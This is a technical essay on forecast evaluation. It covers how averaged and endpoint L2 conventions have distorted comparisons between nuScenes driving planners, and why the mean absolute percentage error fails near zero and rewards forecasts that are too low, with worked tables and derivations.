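The algorithm printed in the paper counts back from the end of the data instead. For 365-day forecasts, it uses three windows with origins 30 days apart. On the dates given, the origins would be 31 January, 1 March and 31 March 2024, all before the stated start of the test period. Either the year-long models stopped training earlier than the paper states, or their training data included at least the first 91 days of the prices they were predicting. Such an overlap would favour all the trained methods over the naive forecast.

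Under either reading, there are very few windows. The text gives three for the 365-day forecasts, while a table lists three test sets with four windows each. With three origins 30 days apart, the first and last windows share 305 of their 365 days, so the window averages cover mostly the same period. The final-step score would depend on three dates: 30 January, 1 March and 31 March 2025. The smoothing helps, because the value on each date is a 30-day average and together the three cover all of January to March 2025. Even so, all the final errors come from a single quarter in one market. The 357 products don't make up for this, since a general fall in phone prices would affect most of them at once.

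According to the appendix, the 365-day forecasts reused the settings chosen for 180-day forecasts. NHITS and N-BEATS were almost equal at 180 days, with average errors of 6.8% over the whole window, but at 365 days NHITS had twice the error of N-BEATS. Settings chosen for the longer window might have narrowed that gap.

The ranking at 365 days is therefore weak evidence about methods with similar scores, and the tests described later would be needed to tell whether the small gaps between them are real. The result for N-BEATS is stronger because it also holds at 180 days, where the windows fit into the test period. N-BEATS again has a larger lead over the naive forecast on the last day than on average.

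The researchers also mix the two scores when judging whether a model trained for a year can replace one trained for 30 days. For ETS, they compare the year-long model's error of 6.9% with the 30-day model's 3.6%. The first is the error on day 30 alone (their table gives it as 6.4%), while the second is an average over days 1 to 30. The 30-day model's error on day 30 alone is 5.8%, so the year-long model was only slightly worse.

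Even that comparison needs a correction for the test dates. The naive forecast has no training, yet its error on day 30 is 5.8% under Protocol 2 and 7.3% under Protocol 3, so the difference must come from the different forecast origins. The N-BEATS error rises less, from 5.2% to 6.3%. This supports the researchers' view that one year-long N-BEATS model could also serve for shorter horizons.

### Two conventions for the same driving data

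In driving research, the same confusion has led to wrong claims about which method is better. nuScenes is a public collection of driving recordings. A planner receives the camera images up to some moment and proposes where the car should be at each half-second over the next three seconds. Researchers score the plan as a six-step forecast of the recorded path. They measure each position's distance in metres from the true one, as in ADE and FDE, and call this the L2 error.

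Papers usually print the error under the headings 1 s, 2 s, 3 s and "Avg.", but the headings can mean two things. *ActiveAD* (2024) sets out both definitions. UniAD, a planner from 2023, reports the error at exactly the stated time. ST-P3, an earlier planner, and VAD, a later one, report the average error from the start up to that time. Let e<sub>h</sub> be the error at step h, averaged over all test samples. With two steps per second, the figures for second k are

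$$A_k=\frac{1}{2k}\sum_{h=1}^{2k}e_h \qquad\qquad E_k=e_{2k}$$

A is the averaged convention and E is the endpoint convention, so at three seconds A is the average over the whole window and E is the score at the final step. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024), which introduces the planner UAD, traces the difference to the planners' published code and lists the earlier planners under both conventions.

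| Planner and convention | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | Avg. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, averaged | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| VAD-Base, averaged | 0.41 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 0.72 |
| ST-P3, averaged | 1.33 | 2.11 | 2.90 | 2.11 |
| UniAD, endpoint | 0.48 | 0.96 | 1.65 | 1.03 |
| VAD-Base, endpoint | 0.54 | 1.15 | 1.98 | 1.22 |
| ST-P3, endpoint | 1.72 | 3.26 | 4.86 | 3.28 |

UniAD has a lower overall error than VAD-Base, the larger version of VAD, under both conventions, so their ranking does not change. The gap is 0.03 metres on the averaged figures and 0.19 metres on the endpoint figures.

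Rankings can change when one planner's endpoint score is compared with another's averaged score. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) state in *VAD* that VAD-Base reduced the average planning error by 30.1% compared with UniAD, from 1.03 to 0.72 metres. UniAD's 1.03 uses the endpoint convention, while VAD-Base's 0.72 uses the averaged convention. Their results table mixes the conventions in the same way, with three-second errors of 1.65 metres for UniAD and 1.05 for VAD-Base. When both planners are scored the same way, VAD-Base is 4% worse than UniAD by the averaged convention and 18% worse by the endpoint convention.

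The paper also reports a 29% fall in the collision rate, from 0.31% to 0.22%, but this too compares UniAD's endpoint figure with VAD-Base's averaged one. UniAD has the lower rate under both conventions, at 0.12% against 0.22% when averaged and 0.31% against 0.43% at the endpoint. Collision rates are harder to compare than distances, though, because according to *ActiveAD*, UniAD's evaluation checked only for collisions with vehicles, while those of ST-P3 and VAD also included pedestrians. None of this affects VAD's other main claim, that it runs faster than UniAD.

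The mixed table is also on the project's code page, where Jiang and colleagues list UniAD's endpoint errors directly above VAD's averaged ones. Anyone who copies baseline figures from there will repeat the mistake.

That table does score VAD and ST-P3 by the same convention, but ST-P3's numbers have a separate fault. As *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) explains, samples from the last three seconds of a recording have no complete future path. Other methods leave out the missing positions, but ST-P3 filled them with positions from a different recording, so it was trained and tested partly on false paths.

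### Why the averaged convention favours the first second

The "Avg." column takes the mean of the figures for one, two and three seconds. Under the averaged convention, this is an average of averages, and the early steps enter it several times. The errors at 0.5 and 1.0 seconds are in all three figures, those at 1.5 and 2.0 seconds are in two, and those at 2.5 and 3.0 seconds are in only one. The early steps also have a larger share of the shorter averages. The weights for the three pairs of steps are

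$$\frac13\left(\frac12+\frac14+\frac16\right)=\frac{11}{36}\qquad \frac13\left(\frac14+\frac16\right)=\frac{5}{36}\qquad \frac13\cdot\frac16=\frac{2}{36}$$

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MOVER*, give the same weights for their own results. They compare with the alternatives as follows, in thirty-sixths.

| Time | 0.5 s | 1.0 s | 1.5 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | 3.0 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
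| Averaged convention | 11 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Plain window average | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Endpoint convention | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The first second has 61% of the weight in the averaged figure, and the last second has 11%. The final step counts six times as much in the endpoint figure as in the averaged one. If the error grew in proportion to time, the averaged figure would be 2.5 times the error at the first step, the plain window average 3.5 times and the endpoint figure 4 times. A planner scored with the averaged convention could therefore appear to have 37.5% less error than an identical one scored with the endpoint convention.

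The weights also affect how much progress the field seems to have made. From UniAD to MOVER, the averaged figure fell from 0.69 to 0.28 metres, or 59%. The endpoint figure fell from 1.03 to 0.55 metres, or 46%. The error at three seconds alone fell from 1.65 to 1.02 metres, or 38%. Planners have improved most in the first second, which has the most weight in the averaged figure.

The scoring convention can also change the measured difference between two versions of one model. Li and colleagues trained their planner with and without a learned rule for allocating attention to different parts of the scene. The learned rule lowered the endpoint error by 11 millimetres at one second, 60 at two seconds and 156 at three seconds. In the "Avg." column, the improvement is 76 millimetres under the endpoint convention and 37 under the averaged one. The averaged figure is less than a quarter of the improvement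 in the car's predicted position at three seconds.

### How often the order really changes

Li and colleagues list ten planners or planner versions with both scores. The order is the same under both conventions, from MOVER with direct data on the car's own motion (0.24 and 0.50 metres) to ST-P3 (2.11 and 3.28 metres). For this group, scoring every planner by the same convention matters far more than which convention is used.

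Two newer planners, ExploreVLA and AutoVLA, are a likely exception. *ExploreVLA* (2026) reports an error of 0.44 metres for its own planner by the averaged convention and 0.77 by the endpoint convention. It reports 0.70 for AutoVLA by the endpoint convention. *Scene-Adaptive Readout and Decoding in Diffusion Driving VLAs* (2026) lists AutoVLA at 0.48 metres in a table whose figures for VAD-Base are averaged. If the AutoVLA figure is also averaged, ExploreVLA is better than AutoVLA on the average but worse at the endpoints.

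UniAD and VAD-Base also appear to change places at one second. VAD-Base is ahead on the averaged error, 0.41 against 0.44 metres, and UniAD is ahead at the endpoint, 0.48 against 0.54. This would mean that VAD-Base was more accurate after half a second and less accurate after a full one. The published figures are enough to work out the errors at the half-second steps:

$$e_1=2A_1-E_1\qquad e_3=4A_2-2A_1-E_2\qquad e_5=6A_3-4A_2-E_3$$

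The published figures are rounded to two decimal places, which can shift these results by up to about 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 metres. The calculation assumes that both rows for a planner describe the same forecasts on the same samples.

| Planner | 0.5 s | 1.0 s | 1.5 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | 3.0 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 0.94 | 1.72 | 2.52 | 3.26 | 4.10 | 4.86 |
| VAD-Base | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 1.15 | 1.52 | 1.98 |
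| UniAD | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.43 | 1.65 |
| UAD | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 1.50 |

The errors of ST-P3 and VAD-Base rise smoothly, but UniAD's rise by 0.08 metres in one half-second and 0.36 in the next. Average position error is unlikely to grow that unevenly, and rounding is too small to explain it. The two rows for UniAD may come from different runs or from evaluations that treated some samples differently.

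This makes the reversal at one second doubtful. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look* (Yang et al., 2026) gives two sets of figures for UniAD, from different sources. One matches the averaged row above. The other has 0.42, 0.64 and 0.91 metres, averaging 0.66, and gives a smoother series of step errors. With the second set, VAD-Base's lead at one second shrinks to 0.01 metres, which rounding alone could explain, and UniAD's lead in the overall average doubles to 0.06 metres.

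The figures for UAD are harder to accept because they imply that its error fell between 1.0 and 1.5 seconds and then tripled by 2.0 seconds. Its reported error is lower than that of another planner, PARA-Drive, by the averaged convention (0.45 against 0.48 metres) but higher by the endpoint convention (0.90 against 0.83), which would be a second reversal. If UAD's error had risen smoothly from one endpoint figure to the next, its averaged figure would be about 0.52 metres and PARA-Drive would be ahead by both conventions.

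### What papers report in 2026

Researchers have known about the problem since at least 2024, when Weng and colleagues made standard evaluation one of the four aims of *PARA-Drive* and set out to compare earlier planners again on a consistent basis. By 2026, several papers report both conventions. Yang and colleagues have separate columns for "ST-P3 metrics" and "UniAD metrics", and *ExploreVLA* and *MOVER* also give both. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) labels most of the averages it collects with the convention used. It lists the planner MindDriver at 0.33 metres by the averaged convention and 0.65 by the endpoint convention. Without the labels, these could be mistaken for results from two very different systems. At least one average in the same table, also 0.33 metres, has no label.

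Some tables still mix averaged and endpoint errors. *Adaptive-WAM* (2026) lists ST-P3's averaged error of 2.11 metres beside endpoint errors of 1.03 for UniAD and 1.22 for VAD-Base. The same table lists OccNet, another planner, at 2.14 metres, which makes ST-P3 seem slightly better. But both *MOVER* and the paper on UAD list 2.14 as OccNet's endpoint error, and ST-P3's endpoint error is 3.28 metres, about 50% larger than OccNet's.

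In other cases, a paper's wording suggests the wrong convention. *Scene-Adaptive Readout and Decoding in Diffusion Driving VLAs* describes its results as errors "at" one, two and three seconds, which suggests the endpoint convention. But its row for VAD-Base (0.17, 0.34 and 0.60 metres) is identical to the averaged results that Jiang and colleagues published for a version of VAD-Base that also receives data on the car's own motion.

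VAD-Base appears in many of these tables, so its figure at three seconds is a quick way to identify which convention its row uses. A value of 1.98 metres is an endpoint error, 1.05 metres is an average without the motion data, and 0.60 metres is an average with it. The other rows need separate checks because they may come from papers that used the other convention.

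## Why does percentage error fail when true values are close to zero?

The driving studies measured errors in metres, but the study of second-hand prices used percentages, as many businesses do. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, lists four surveys of forecasters in businesses and organisations. The share of respondents who used the absolute percentage error was 9% in the earliest survey, from 1982, and between 44% and 52% in the other three, from 1995 to 2007.

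Without percentages, the series with the largest numbers can decide the result. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, cite a reanalysis of the M-Competition, a forecasting contest with 1,001 series. Five of those series dominated the ranking of methods by root mean square error, and the other 996 hardly affected it. Dividing each error by the true value prevents this, but it gives very small true values the same kind of influence instead.

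### Small values get large weights

Let e<sub>h</sub> be the error at step h and y<sub>h</sub> the true value. Over one prediction window,

$$\text{MAPE}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{|e_h|}{|y_h|}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}w_h\,|e_h|\qquad\text{with}\qquad w_h=\frac{1}{|y_h|}$$

MAPE is an average of absolute errors, each weighted by the inverse of the true value's magnitude. *Using the Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models* (2015) shows that finding the model with the lowest MAPE is equivalent to finding the one with the lowest weighted absolute error. An error of one unit counts as 1% when the true value is 100, 100% when it is 1, and 10,000% when it is 0.01. The weight is undefined when the true value is zero.

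In the following example, the forecast is 5 units too high at every step.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Window average | Final step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 100 | 50 | 10 | 1 | | |
| Forecast | 105 | 55 | 15 | 6 | | |
| APE | 5% | 10% | 50% | 500% | 141% | 500% |

Step 4 accounts for 88% of the window average. Even if the forecasts for the other three steps had been perfect, the average would still have been 125%.

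If the same series runs in reverse, rising from 1 to 100, and the forecast is still 5 too high at every step, the window average is still 141%, but the final-step score falls from 500% to 5%. The error in units is the same in both cases, so this hundredfold difference comes entirely from the last true value.

Averaging over the window does not fix the problem, because the 500% error is still in the average wherever it falls. Adding more series or origins doesn't reliably help either, since each one may bring in another tiny true value. In *Towards High Performance, Portability, and Productivity* (2020), which predicts how long programs take to run, the shortest 30% of runs supplied about 80% of the overall MAPE. For one neural network, MAPE was 128% on those runs, 15% on the rest and 49% overall. The researchers then left the shortest runs out of their reported results. The 15% describes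 the longer runs fairly, but a reader who overlooks the exclusion will think the network's overall error is about a third of what it is.

In hourly or daily data, small values often come at predictable times. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) tests a model of bicycle rentals in Seoul whose typical error was about 14 bicycles. That error may be minor when demand is high, but the quiet periods dominated the percentage score. A final-step score is even more sensitive to such a cycle. If every forecast starts at the quietest hour and the window covers a whole number of days, every final error is divided by a small true value.

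Small values can also change which forecast scores best. *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* (2025) compares three sets of predictions for areas of different sizes. In the first set, every area has an APE of 2. The second set has smaller errors everywhere except in the smallest area, yet its MAPE is worse, at 2.5. The third has a much larger error in the largest area but slightly smaller ones elsewhere, and its MAPE improves to 1.97. A loss function that accounts for each area's size ranks the three sets in the opposite order. The same arithmetic applies to the steps in a forecast window when one true value is very low.

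### The series' own trend changes which steps count

If the first and last steps have errors of the same size in the units of the series, the last error counts y<sub>1</sub>/y<sub>H</sub> times as much as the first. It counts twice as much if the true values halve between those steps, and a tenth as much if they grow tenfold. The window average gives every APE the same weight, 1/H, so a unit of error counts more at steps where the true value is smaller. This favours forecasts that are accurate early on a rising series and late on a falling one.

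This can make a level error look like a trend error. In the example above, the forecast falls at exactly the right rate, so a straight line fitted to its errors in the original units is flat. As percentages of the true values, the signed errors are −5%, −10%, −50% and −500%, and the fitted line falls by 152.5 percentage points per step. Dividing the window average by the final-step score is just as misleading. The ratio is 0.28 in this example, close to the 0.25 of a four-step forecast that is perfect until the last step, and 28 in the reversed series.

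The ratio and the split into level, trend and residual are therefore safest to compute in the original units, unless the true values stay roughly constant within the window. Dividing every error by one total or average for the whole series gives errors within a window equal weight. However, Hewamalage and colleagues note that the same error then counts for less on a series with a strong upward trend than on a flat one.

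### Zeros, negative values and temperatures

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, argue that many popular measures can be infinite or undefined on ordinary data. Textbooks at the time recommended one of these measures, the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), and it had been the main measure in the M-Competition. Hyndman and Koehler applied four simple forecasting methods to three real series: monthly sales of a lubricant, monthly returns on Disney shares, and a series from the later M3-Competition.

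The lubricant sales and the Disney returns both include exact zeros. Percentage error divides by the true value, so at these points it is infinite for a wrong forecast and undefined for a correct one, which gives zero divided by zero. Some consecutive values in the M3 series are identical, so the naive forecast has zero error there. This causes division by zero in a different group of measures, which divide by the naive forecast's error.

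Hyndman and Koehler stress that these series are not unusual, since sales data for goods that sell only occasionally contain many zeros, and many other series have negative values. Of the measures they compared, only their own, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), could score all three series. MASE divides the forecast's average error by the average error of a naive forecast on past data.

The Disney series also shows why avoiding exact zeros isn't enough. If a share returns 0.1% in a month and the forecast was 0.5%, the APE is 400%. If it returns 8% and the forecast was 4%, the error is ten times as large in percentage points, but the APE is only 50%. A MAPE for returns therefore mostly reflects the errors in months when the price barely moved.

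Some forecasting software avoids dividing by zero by leaving out every period with a true value of zero. Kolassa warns in *Shortcomings of the MAPE* that the score is then the same whether the forecast for such a period was 100 or 1,000. The symmetric MAPE, a common substitute, has nearly the same fault. Kolassa (2026) notes in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error* that when the true value is zero, the symmetric MAPE is 2 whatever the forecast.

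Percentage error can mislead even when values are large if the zero point is arbitrary. Armstrong and Collopy restrict MAPE to data with a meaningful zero, such as sales or population, where zero means there is none of the quantity. Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit does not meet this condition. Suppose the true temperatures on two days are 1°C and 20°C. One forecaster predicts 2°C and 20°C, and another predicts 1°C and 30°C. In Celsius, their MAPEs are 50% and 25%, so the second forecaster scores better despite a ten-degree error. In Fahrenheit, the same forecasts have MAPEs of 2.7% and 13.2%, so the first forecaster scores better.

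### Forecasts that are too high can lose more

If neither the forecast nor the true value can be negative, the APE is at most 100% when the forecast is too low but has no upper limit when the forecast is too high. Armstrong and Collopy list this as the second disadvantage of MAPE.

A forecast of zero has an APE of exactly 100% whenever the true value is positive. In the four-step example, predicting zero at every step would give a window average of 100%, better than the 141% of the forecast that was always 5 too high. Yet the zero forecast's average error would be 40 units, eight times the other forecast's error of 5.

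For a given true value, MAPE gives errors of the same size the same penalty, so forecasts of 90 and 110 are both 10% away from a true value of 100. The asymmetry appears when the forecast and the true value are swapped. A forecast of 100 for a true value of 150 is wrong by 33%, while a forecast of 150 for a true value of 100 is wrong by 50%. Both examples come from *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on the blog Hyndsight. In it, Hyndman also admits that the 2006 paper with Koehler was wrong to say that MAPE penalizes positive errors, which come from forecasts that are too low, more heavily.

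Hyndman doubts that the long debate over symmetry has been useful, because whether symmetry matters depends on the problem. It matters a great deal for judging a trend. The next table shows one series that doubles at every step and another that halves. Both are at 100 at the origin, and the naive forecast stays at 100.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Window average | Final step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
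| True value, doubling | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | | |
| APE of the naive forecast | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 93.8% | 76.6% | 93.8% |
| True value, halving | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 | | |
| APE of the naive forecast | 100% | 300% | 700% | 1,500% | 650% | 1,500% |

The forecaster misses an equally strong trend in both cases, but the percentage error for missing the fall is more than eight times as large when averaged over the window and 16 times as large at the final step. If a non-negative forecast misses a rise by being too low, its error can't exceed 100%, however steep the rise. An epidemic forecaster who fails to predict an outbreak could therefore have a better MAPE than one who fails to predict its end.

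### The forecast that minimises MAPE

A forecaster who is unsure of the outcome can take advantage of this by predicting a low value. Suppose the true value is equally likely to be 50, 100 or 150.

| Forecast | APE if 50 | APE if 100 | APE if 150 | Expected APE | Expected error in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 50% | 66.7% | 38.9% | 50 |
| 100 | 100% | 0% | 33.3% | 44.4% | 33.3 |
| 150 | 200% | 50% | 0% | 83.3% | 50 |

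The best forecast under MAPE is 50, the lowest possible outcome, although 100 is both the mean and the median. Raising the forecast from 50 to 51 raises the APE by 2 percentage points if the true value is 50. It lowers the APE by 1 point if the true value is 100 and by two-thirds of a point if the true value is 150. The increase is larger than the two decreases combined, so the forecaster should stay at 50.

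Gneiting gives the general result. Let f(y) be the probability density of a positive outcome Y, and let x be the forecast. The expected APE is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|x-Y|}{Y}\right]=\int_0^\infty |x-y|\;\frac{f(y)}{y}\,dy$$

This is an expected absolute error with f(y)/y in place of the density f(y). The median minimises expected absolute error, so the best forecast under MAPE is the median of the distribution with density proportional to f(y)/y. Dividing by y gives small values more weight, which pulls the median down. In the example with three outcomes, the new weights are in the ratio 6 to 3 to 2, so 50 has 6/11 of the total weight and is the median.

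Kolassa suggests teaching this with dice. The average roll of a fair die is 3.5, but the forecast with the lowest expected absolute percentage error is 2, because dividing each error by the actual roll puts 61% of the weight on rolls of 1 and 2. This happens when outcomes vary a lot relative to their average size, even if none of them is very close to zero.

Percentage error gives absurd results when values very close to zero are common. In a simulation of 100,000 days, Gneiting compares three forecasters of a volatile asset whose value is the square of a normal variable. The long-run average value is 1. The statistician knows the process and predicts the true mean for each day, while the optimist always predicts 5 and the pessimist always predicts 0.05. The last column gives the average APE as a multiple of the true value, not as a percentage.

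| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Mean APE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 |

The pessimist, who knows nothing about the process, has by far the lowest APE. The pessimist also has the lowest absolute error, by a very small margin, because the statistician predicts the mean, whereas predicting the median, which is less than half the mean here, minimises expected absolute error. Switching to the median easily solves that problem, and a fourth forecaster who predicted it had an absolute error of only 0.86.

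APE has no such solution, because the asset's value is too likely to be near zero for the reweighted distribution to exist. Gneiting points out that a smaller positive forecast always does better. A forecast of 0.0000000001 had an average APE of 1.00, or 100%, the same as a forecast of zero. The expected APE of any fixed positive forecast is infinite here, so the huge averages in the table depend on the smallest values that happened to occur.

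Low forecasts also have an advantage under MAPE even if they were not designed to minimise it. *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* (2017) finds that choosing among competing methods by MAPE systematically selects those whose predictions are too low. A company that compares forecasters this way may therefore pick one who underestimates sales, and then run short of stock.

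### A downward trend that does not exist

Uncertainty usually grows with the horizon, so the low bias grows too. The forecast with the best MAPE can therefore have the wrong trend, whereas a constant bias would affect only its level.

A geometric random walk shows this exactly. It is a common simple model of prices, in which each step multiplies the value by a random factor. Let the logarithm of each factor be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σ², independently of the others. After h steps from a starting value y<sub>0</sub>,

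$$\log Y_h\sim N\!\left(\log y_0,\;\sigma^2h\right)$$

The median is y<sub>0</sub> at every step, so the series is as likely to end above its starting value as below it. To find the best forecast under MAPE, write u for log y. Dividing the density by y multiplies it by e<sup>−u</sup>, and completing the square gives

$$e^{-u}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(u-\log y_0)^2}{2\sigma^2h}\right)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(u-\log y_0+\sigma^2h)^2}{2\sigma^2h}\right)$$

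The reweighted distribution has the same shape on the log scale, but its centre has moved down by σ²h. Its median is the forecast that minimises the expected APE:

$$x_h=y_0\,e^{-\sigma^2h}$$

Kolassa gives the same formula for a single lognormal outcome. Over a whole window, the formula gives a path that falls at every step. The three possible targets below assume a starting value of 100 and σ = 0.1, which means a typical step changes the value by about 10%.

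| Step | 1 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mean | 100.5 | 103.0 | 106.2 |
| Best forecast under MAPE | 99.0 | 94.2 | 88.7 |

The best forecast under MAPE falls by 11% over 12 steps, although the median doesn't move and a few very large outcomes raise the mean by 6%.

Percentage error rewards the false fall whether the score covers the whole window or only the final step. At step 12, the expected APE is 28.8% for the naive forecast, which equals the median here, and 27.1% for the falling forecast. Averaged over all 12 steps, the figures are 19.9% and 19.2%. The advantage is larger at the final step because uncertainty is greatest there, so scoring only that step strengthens the incentive to forecast a false fall.

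The bias can make the forecast with the best expected MAPE fall while the median rises. If the median grows by a factor of e<sup>g</sup> at each step, that forecast changes by a factor of e<sup>g−σ²</sup>. With σ = 0.1 and g = 0.005, the median rises by 6% over 12 steps and the forecast falls by 6%.

The size of the false fall depends on σ²h. With σ = 0.02, it is only 0.5% after 12 steps, which few users would notice, but 14% after 365 steps. Long windows and volatile series are therefore affected most, even if the values never come close to zero.

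### A simulation with and without zeros

In *Foundation or Formula*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) ask whether TimesFM-3 should replace classical forecasting methods. TimesFM-3 is a neural network that Google Research released in August 2026. Its developers trained it on a very large collection of series so that it can forecast new ones without further training. Ebrahim et al. tested it on series with known properties, which they generated themselves so that the network could not have seen them before.

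The researchers generated 200 series for each combination of nine random processes and four lengths of history, from 24 to 200 observations, for a total of 7,200 series. Every method forecast the next 12 steps. The classical methods were automatic versions of ARIMA and ETS, Theta, an average of those three, and the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle. They fixed the processes, methods and main measures before making any forecasts.

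The paper mainly uses MASE but also reports MAPE, so its data had to suit a percentage measure. Most of the series start near 100 or fluctuate around it, and two of the processes were adjusted before forecasting to keep their values away from zero.

Ebrahim and colleagues report that different methods came first on MAPE and MASE for one of the seasonal processes. The seasonal naive forecast had the lowest MAPE, at 2.36%, followed by TimesFM-3 at 2.80% and ARIMA at 2.86%. On MASE, ARIMA came first for histories of 48 observations or more. They attribute the difference to the asymmetry of MAPE.

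Their tables suggest a simpler explanation. They give one MAPE per process, apparently averaged over all four lengths of history, but a separate MASE for each length. With only 24 observations, ARIMA did very badly, with a MASE of 2.28 against 1.03 for the seasonal naive forecast. The following comparison averages MASE over the four lengths as well, and includes the only process for which MAPE and MASE then give different winners.

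| Process and measure | Seasonal naive | Theta | ETS | ARIMA | Average of three | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal, MAPE | 2.36% | 7.47% | 4.99% | 2.86% | 4.54% | 2.80% |
| Seasonal, MASE | 1.03 | 3.29 | 2.20 | 1.27 | 2.00 | 1.23 |
| Drifting, MAPE | 9.51% | 9.28% | 9.88% | 10.08% | 9.39% | 9.21% |
| Drifting, MASE | 4.33 | 4.31 | 4.41 | 4.52 | 4.26 | 4.31 |

On the seasonal process, all six methods rank in the same order on MAPE and MASE. On the drifting process, a random walk with an upward drift, TimesFM-3 has the lowest MAPE and the average of three methods has the lowest MASE. The margins are 2% and 1%, too small to be good evidence of a real difference in ranking. On the other six processes where MAPE exists, the same method is best on both measures.

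The simulation is therefore weak evidence that MAPE distorts rankings when values stay far from zero. In most of these processes, the values are large and vary by only a few percent within the window, so the weights are nearly equal and the bias toward low forecasts is tiny. Second-hand phone prices are also far from zero, but their decline over a year makes the weights less equal.

The ninth process simulates a product that sells only occasionally. In each period, the probability of a sale is 0.3, and the average sale is 5 units. MAPE was undefined for all 800 series, since about 70% of the values are zero and the chance of 12 consecutive periods without a zero is about one in two million. Even if only one value in twenty were zero, 46% of 12-step windows would contain at least one zero and have an undefined MAPE. The final-step score would be undefined in just 5% of cases, but only because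 it ignores the other eleven steps.

Leaving out the zeros would bias the forecast high instead of low. Demand in this process averages 1.5 units per period, including the periods without a sale. If the score counts only periods with a sale, the constant forecast with the lowest expected APE is 4 units. A shop that ordered 4 units in each of the 12 periods would buy 48 and sell about 18.

MASE can score all of these series, but it gives better scores to forecasts that are too low. More than half the values are zero, so the median is zero. Ebrahim and colleagues found that a forecast of zero at every step had a lower MASE than TimesFM-3 or any other method they tested at all four lengths of history, even though a shop that followed this forecast would never order anything.

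## Which error measures cope with small values and still show a wrong trend?

A replacement for MAPE must give a usable score when true values are at or near zero. It must also preserve how errors change from step to step, or a level error will look like a trend error. The earlier four-step example tests both requirements. The true values are 100, 50, 10 and 1, and the forecast is always 5 too high, so its trend is right but its MAPE is 141%.

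### Repairs that keep percentages

Many forecasters keep MAPE and change only how it treats small values. The table applies four such changes to the example. In the last column, the final true value is 0 instead of 1 and the final forecast is 5 instead of 6, so every error is still 5 units.

| Repair | Last value 1 | Last value 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 141% | undefined |
| Drop steps with a true value of zero | 141% | 22% |
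| Add 1 to every denominator | 78% | 140% |
| Use a denominator of at least 10 | 29% | 29% |
| Cap each APE at 100% | 41% | 41% |

Dropping zeros cuts the score from 141% to 22% when the last value changes from 1 to 0, although the forecast is no better. It also leaves this window without a final-step score. *HopFormer* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) leaves exact zeros out of MAPE but keeps every other value, however small. On hourly electricity prices, the neural network TFT had a slightly lower MAPE than the paper's own method (33.3% against 34.4%), but its MASE, which keeps the zeros, was 41% higher. Electricity prices can fall close to zero, so a few hours of very low prices may explain why the two measures rank the methods differently.

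The score depends heavily on the size of any constant the forecaster adds. With a constant of 0.01 instead of 1, the window average in the last column would be over 12,000%. The choice of constant also depends on the units, since adding 1 means adding one phone if sales are recorded singly and a thousand phones if they are recorded in thousands. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a measure, introduced by Suilin in 2017, that adds 0.1 to the sum of the forecast and the true value and replaces any result below 0.6 with 0.6. They object that no single threshold can suit both a series that reaches 1,000 and one that stays between 0 and 1.

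A minimum denominator is easiest to justify for counts. Potter, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset in Psychiatric Inpatient Youths*, predict how many episodes will begin in an upcoming window. They divide the error by the observed count or by 1, whichever is larger. Because counts are whole numbers, the minimum matters only in windows with no episodes, where a forecast of three has an error of 300%.

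Capping replaces every APE above a limit with the limit, while trimming drops the most extreme ones. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, studied monthly sales forecasts that software produced and experts then adjusted. The adjusted forecasts had a MAPE 9 percentage points higher than the software's without trimming, but less than 3 points higher with 2% trimming. They object to both methods because APEs have a long tail only on the high side, so capping or trimming biases the average.

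Minimum denominators and caps can also hide a wrong trend. For the earlier series that halves at every step, the naive forecast's APEs rise from 100% to 1,500% over four steps. A 100% cap makes them all equal, so the growing percentage error looks constant.

If a measure is undefined for some data, *Phorecaster 365* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026) recommends reporting which forecasts are affected instead of silently substituting an arbitrary constant. Percentage errors are unnecessary when all the series have the same units and a similar scale. *Nexus* (2026) reports MAPE for other data but uses the mean absolute error in degrees for air temperature, which crosses zero.

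### Four substitutes for MAPE

Let y<sub>h</sub> be the true value at step h, ŷ<sub>h</sub> the forecast and e<sub>h</sub> the signed error. Four common substitutes are the weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE), symmetric MAPE, the mean absolute log ratio and MASE:

$$\text{WAPE}=\frac{\sum_h |e_h|}{\sum_h |y_h|}\qquad\qquad \text{symmetric MAPE}=\frac1H\sum_h\frac{2|e_h|}{|y_h|+|\hat y_h|}$$

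$$\text{log ratio}=\frac1H\sum_h\left|\ln\frac{\hat y_h}{y_h}\right|\qquad\qquad \text{MASE}=\frac1H\sum_h\frac{|e_h|}{a}$$

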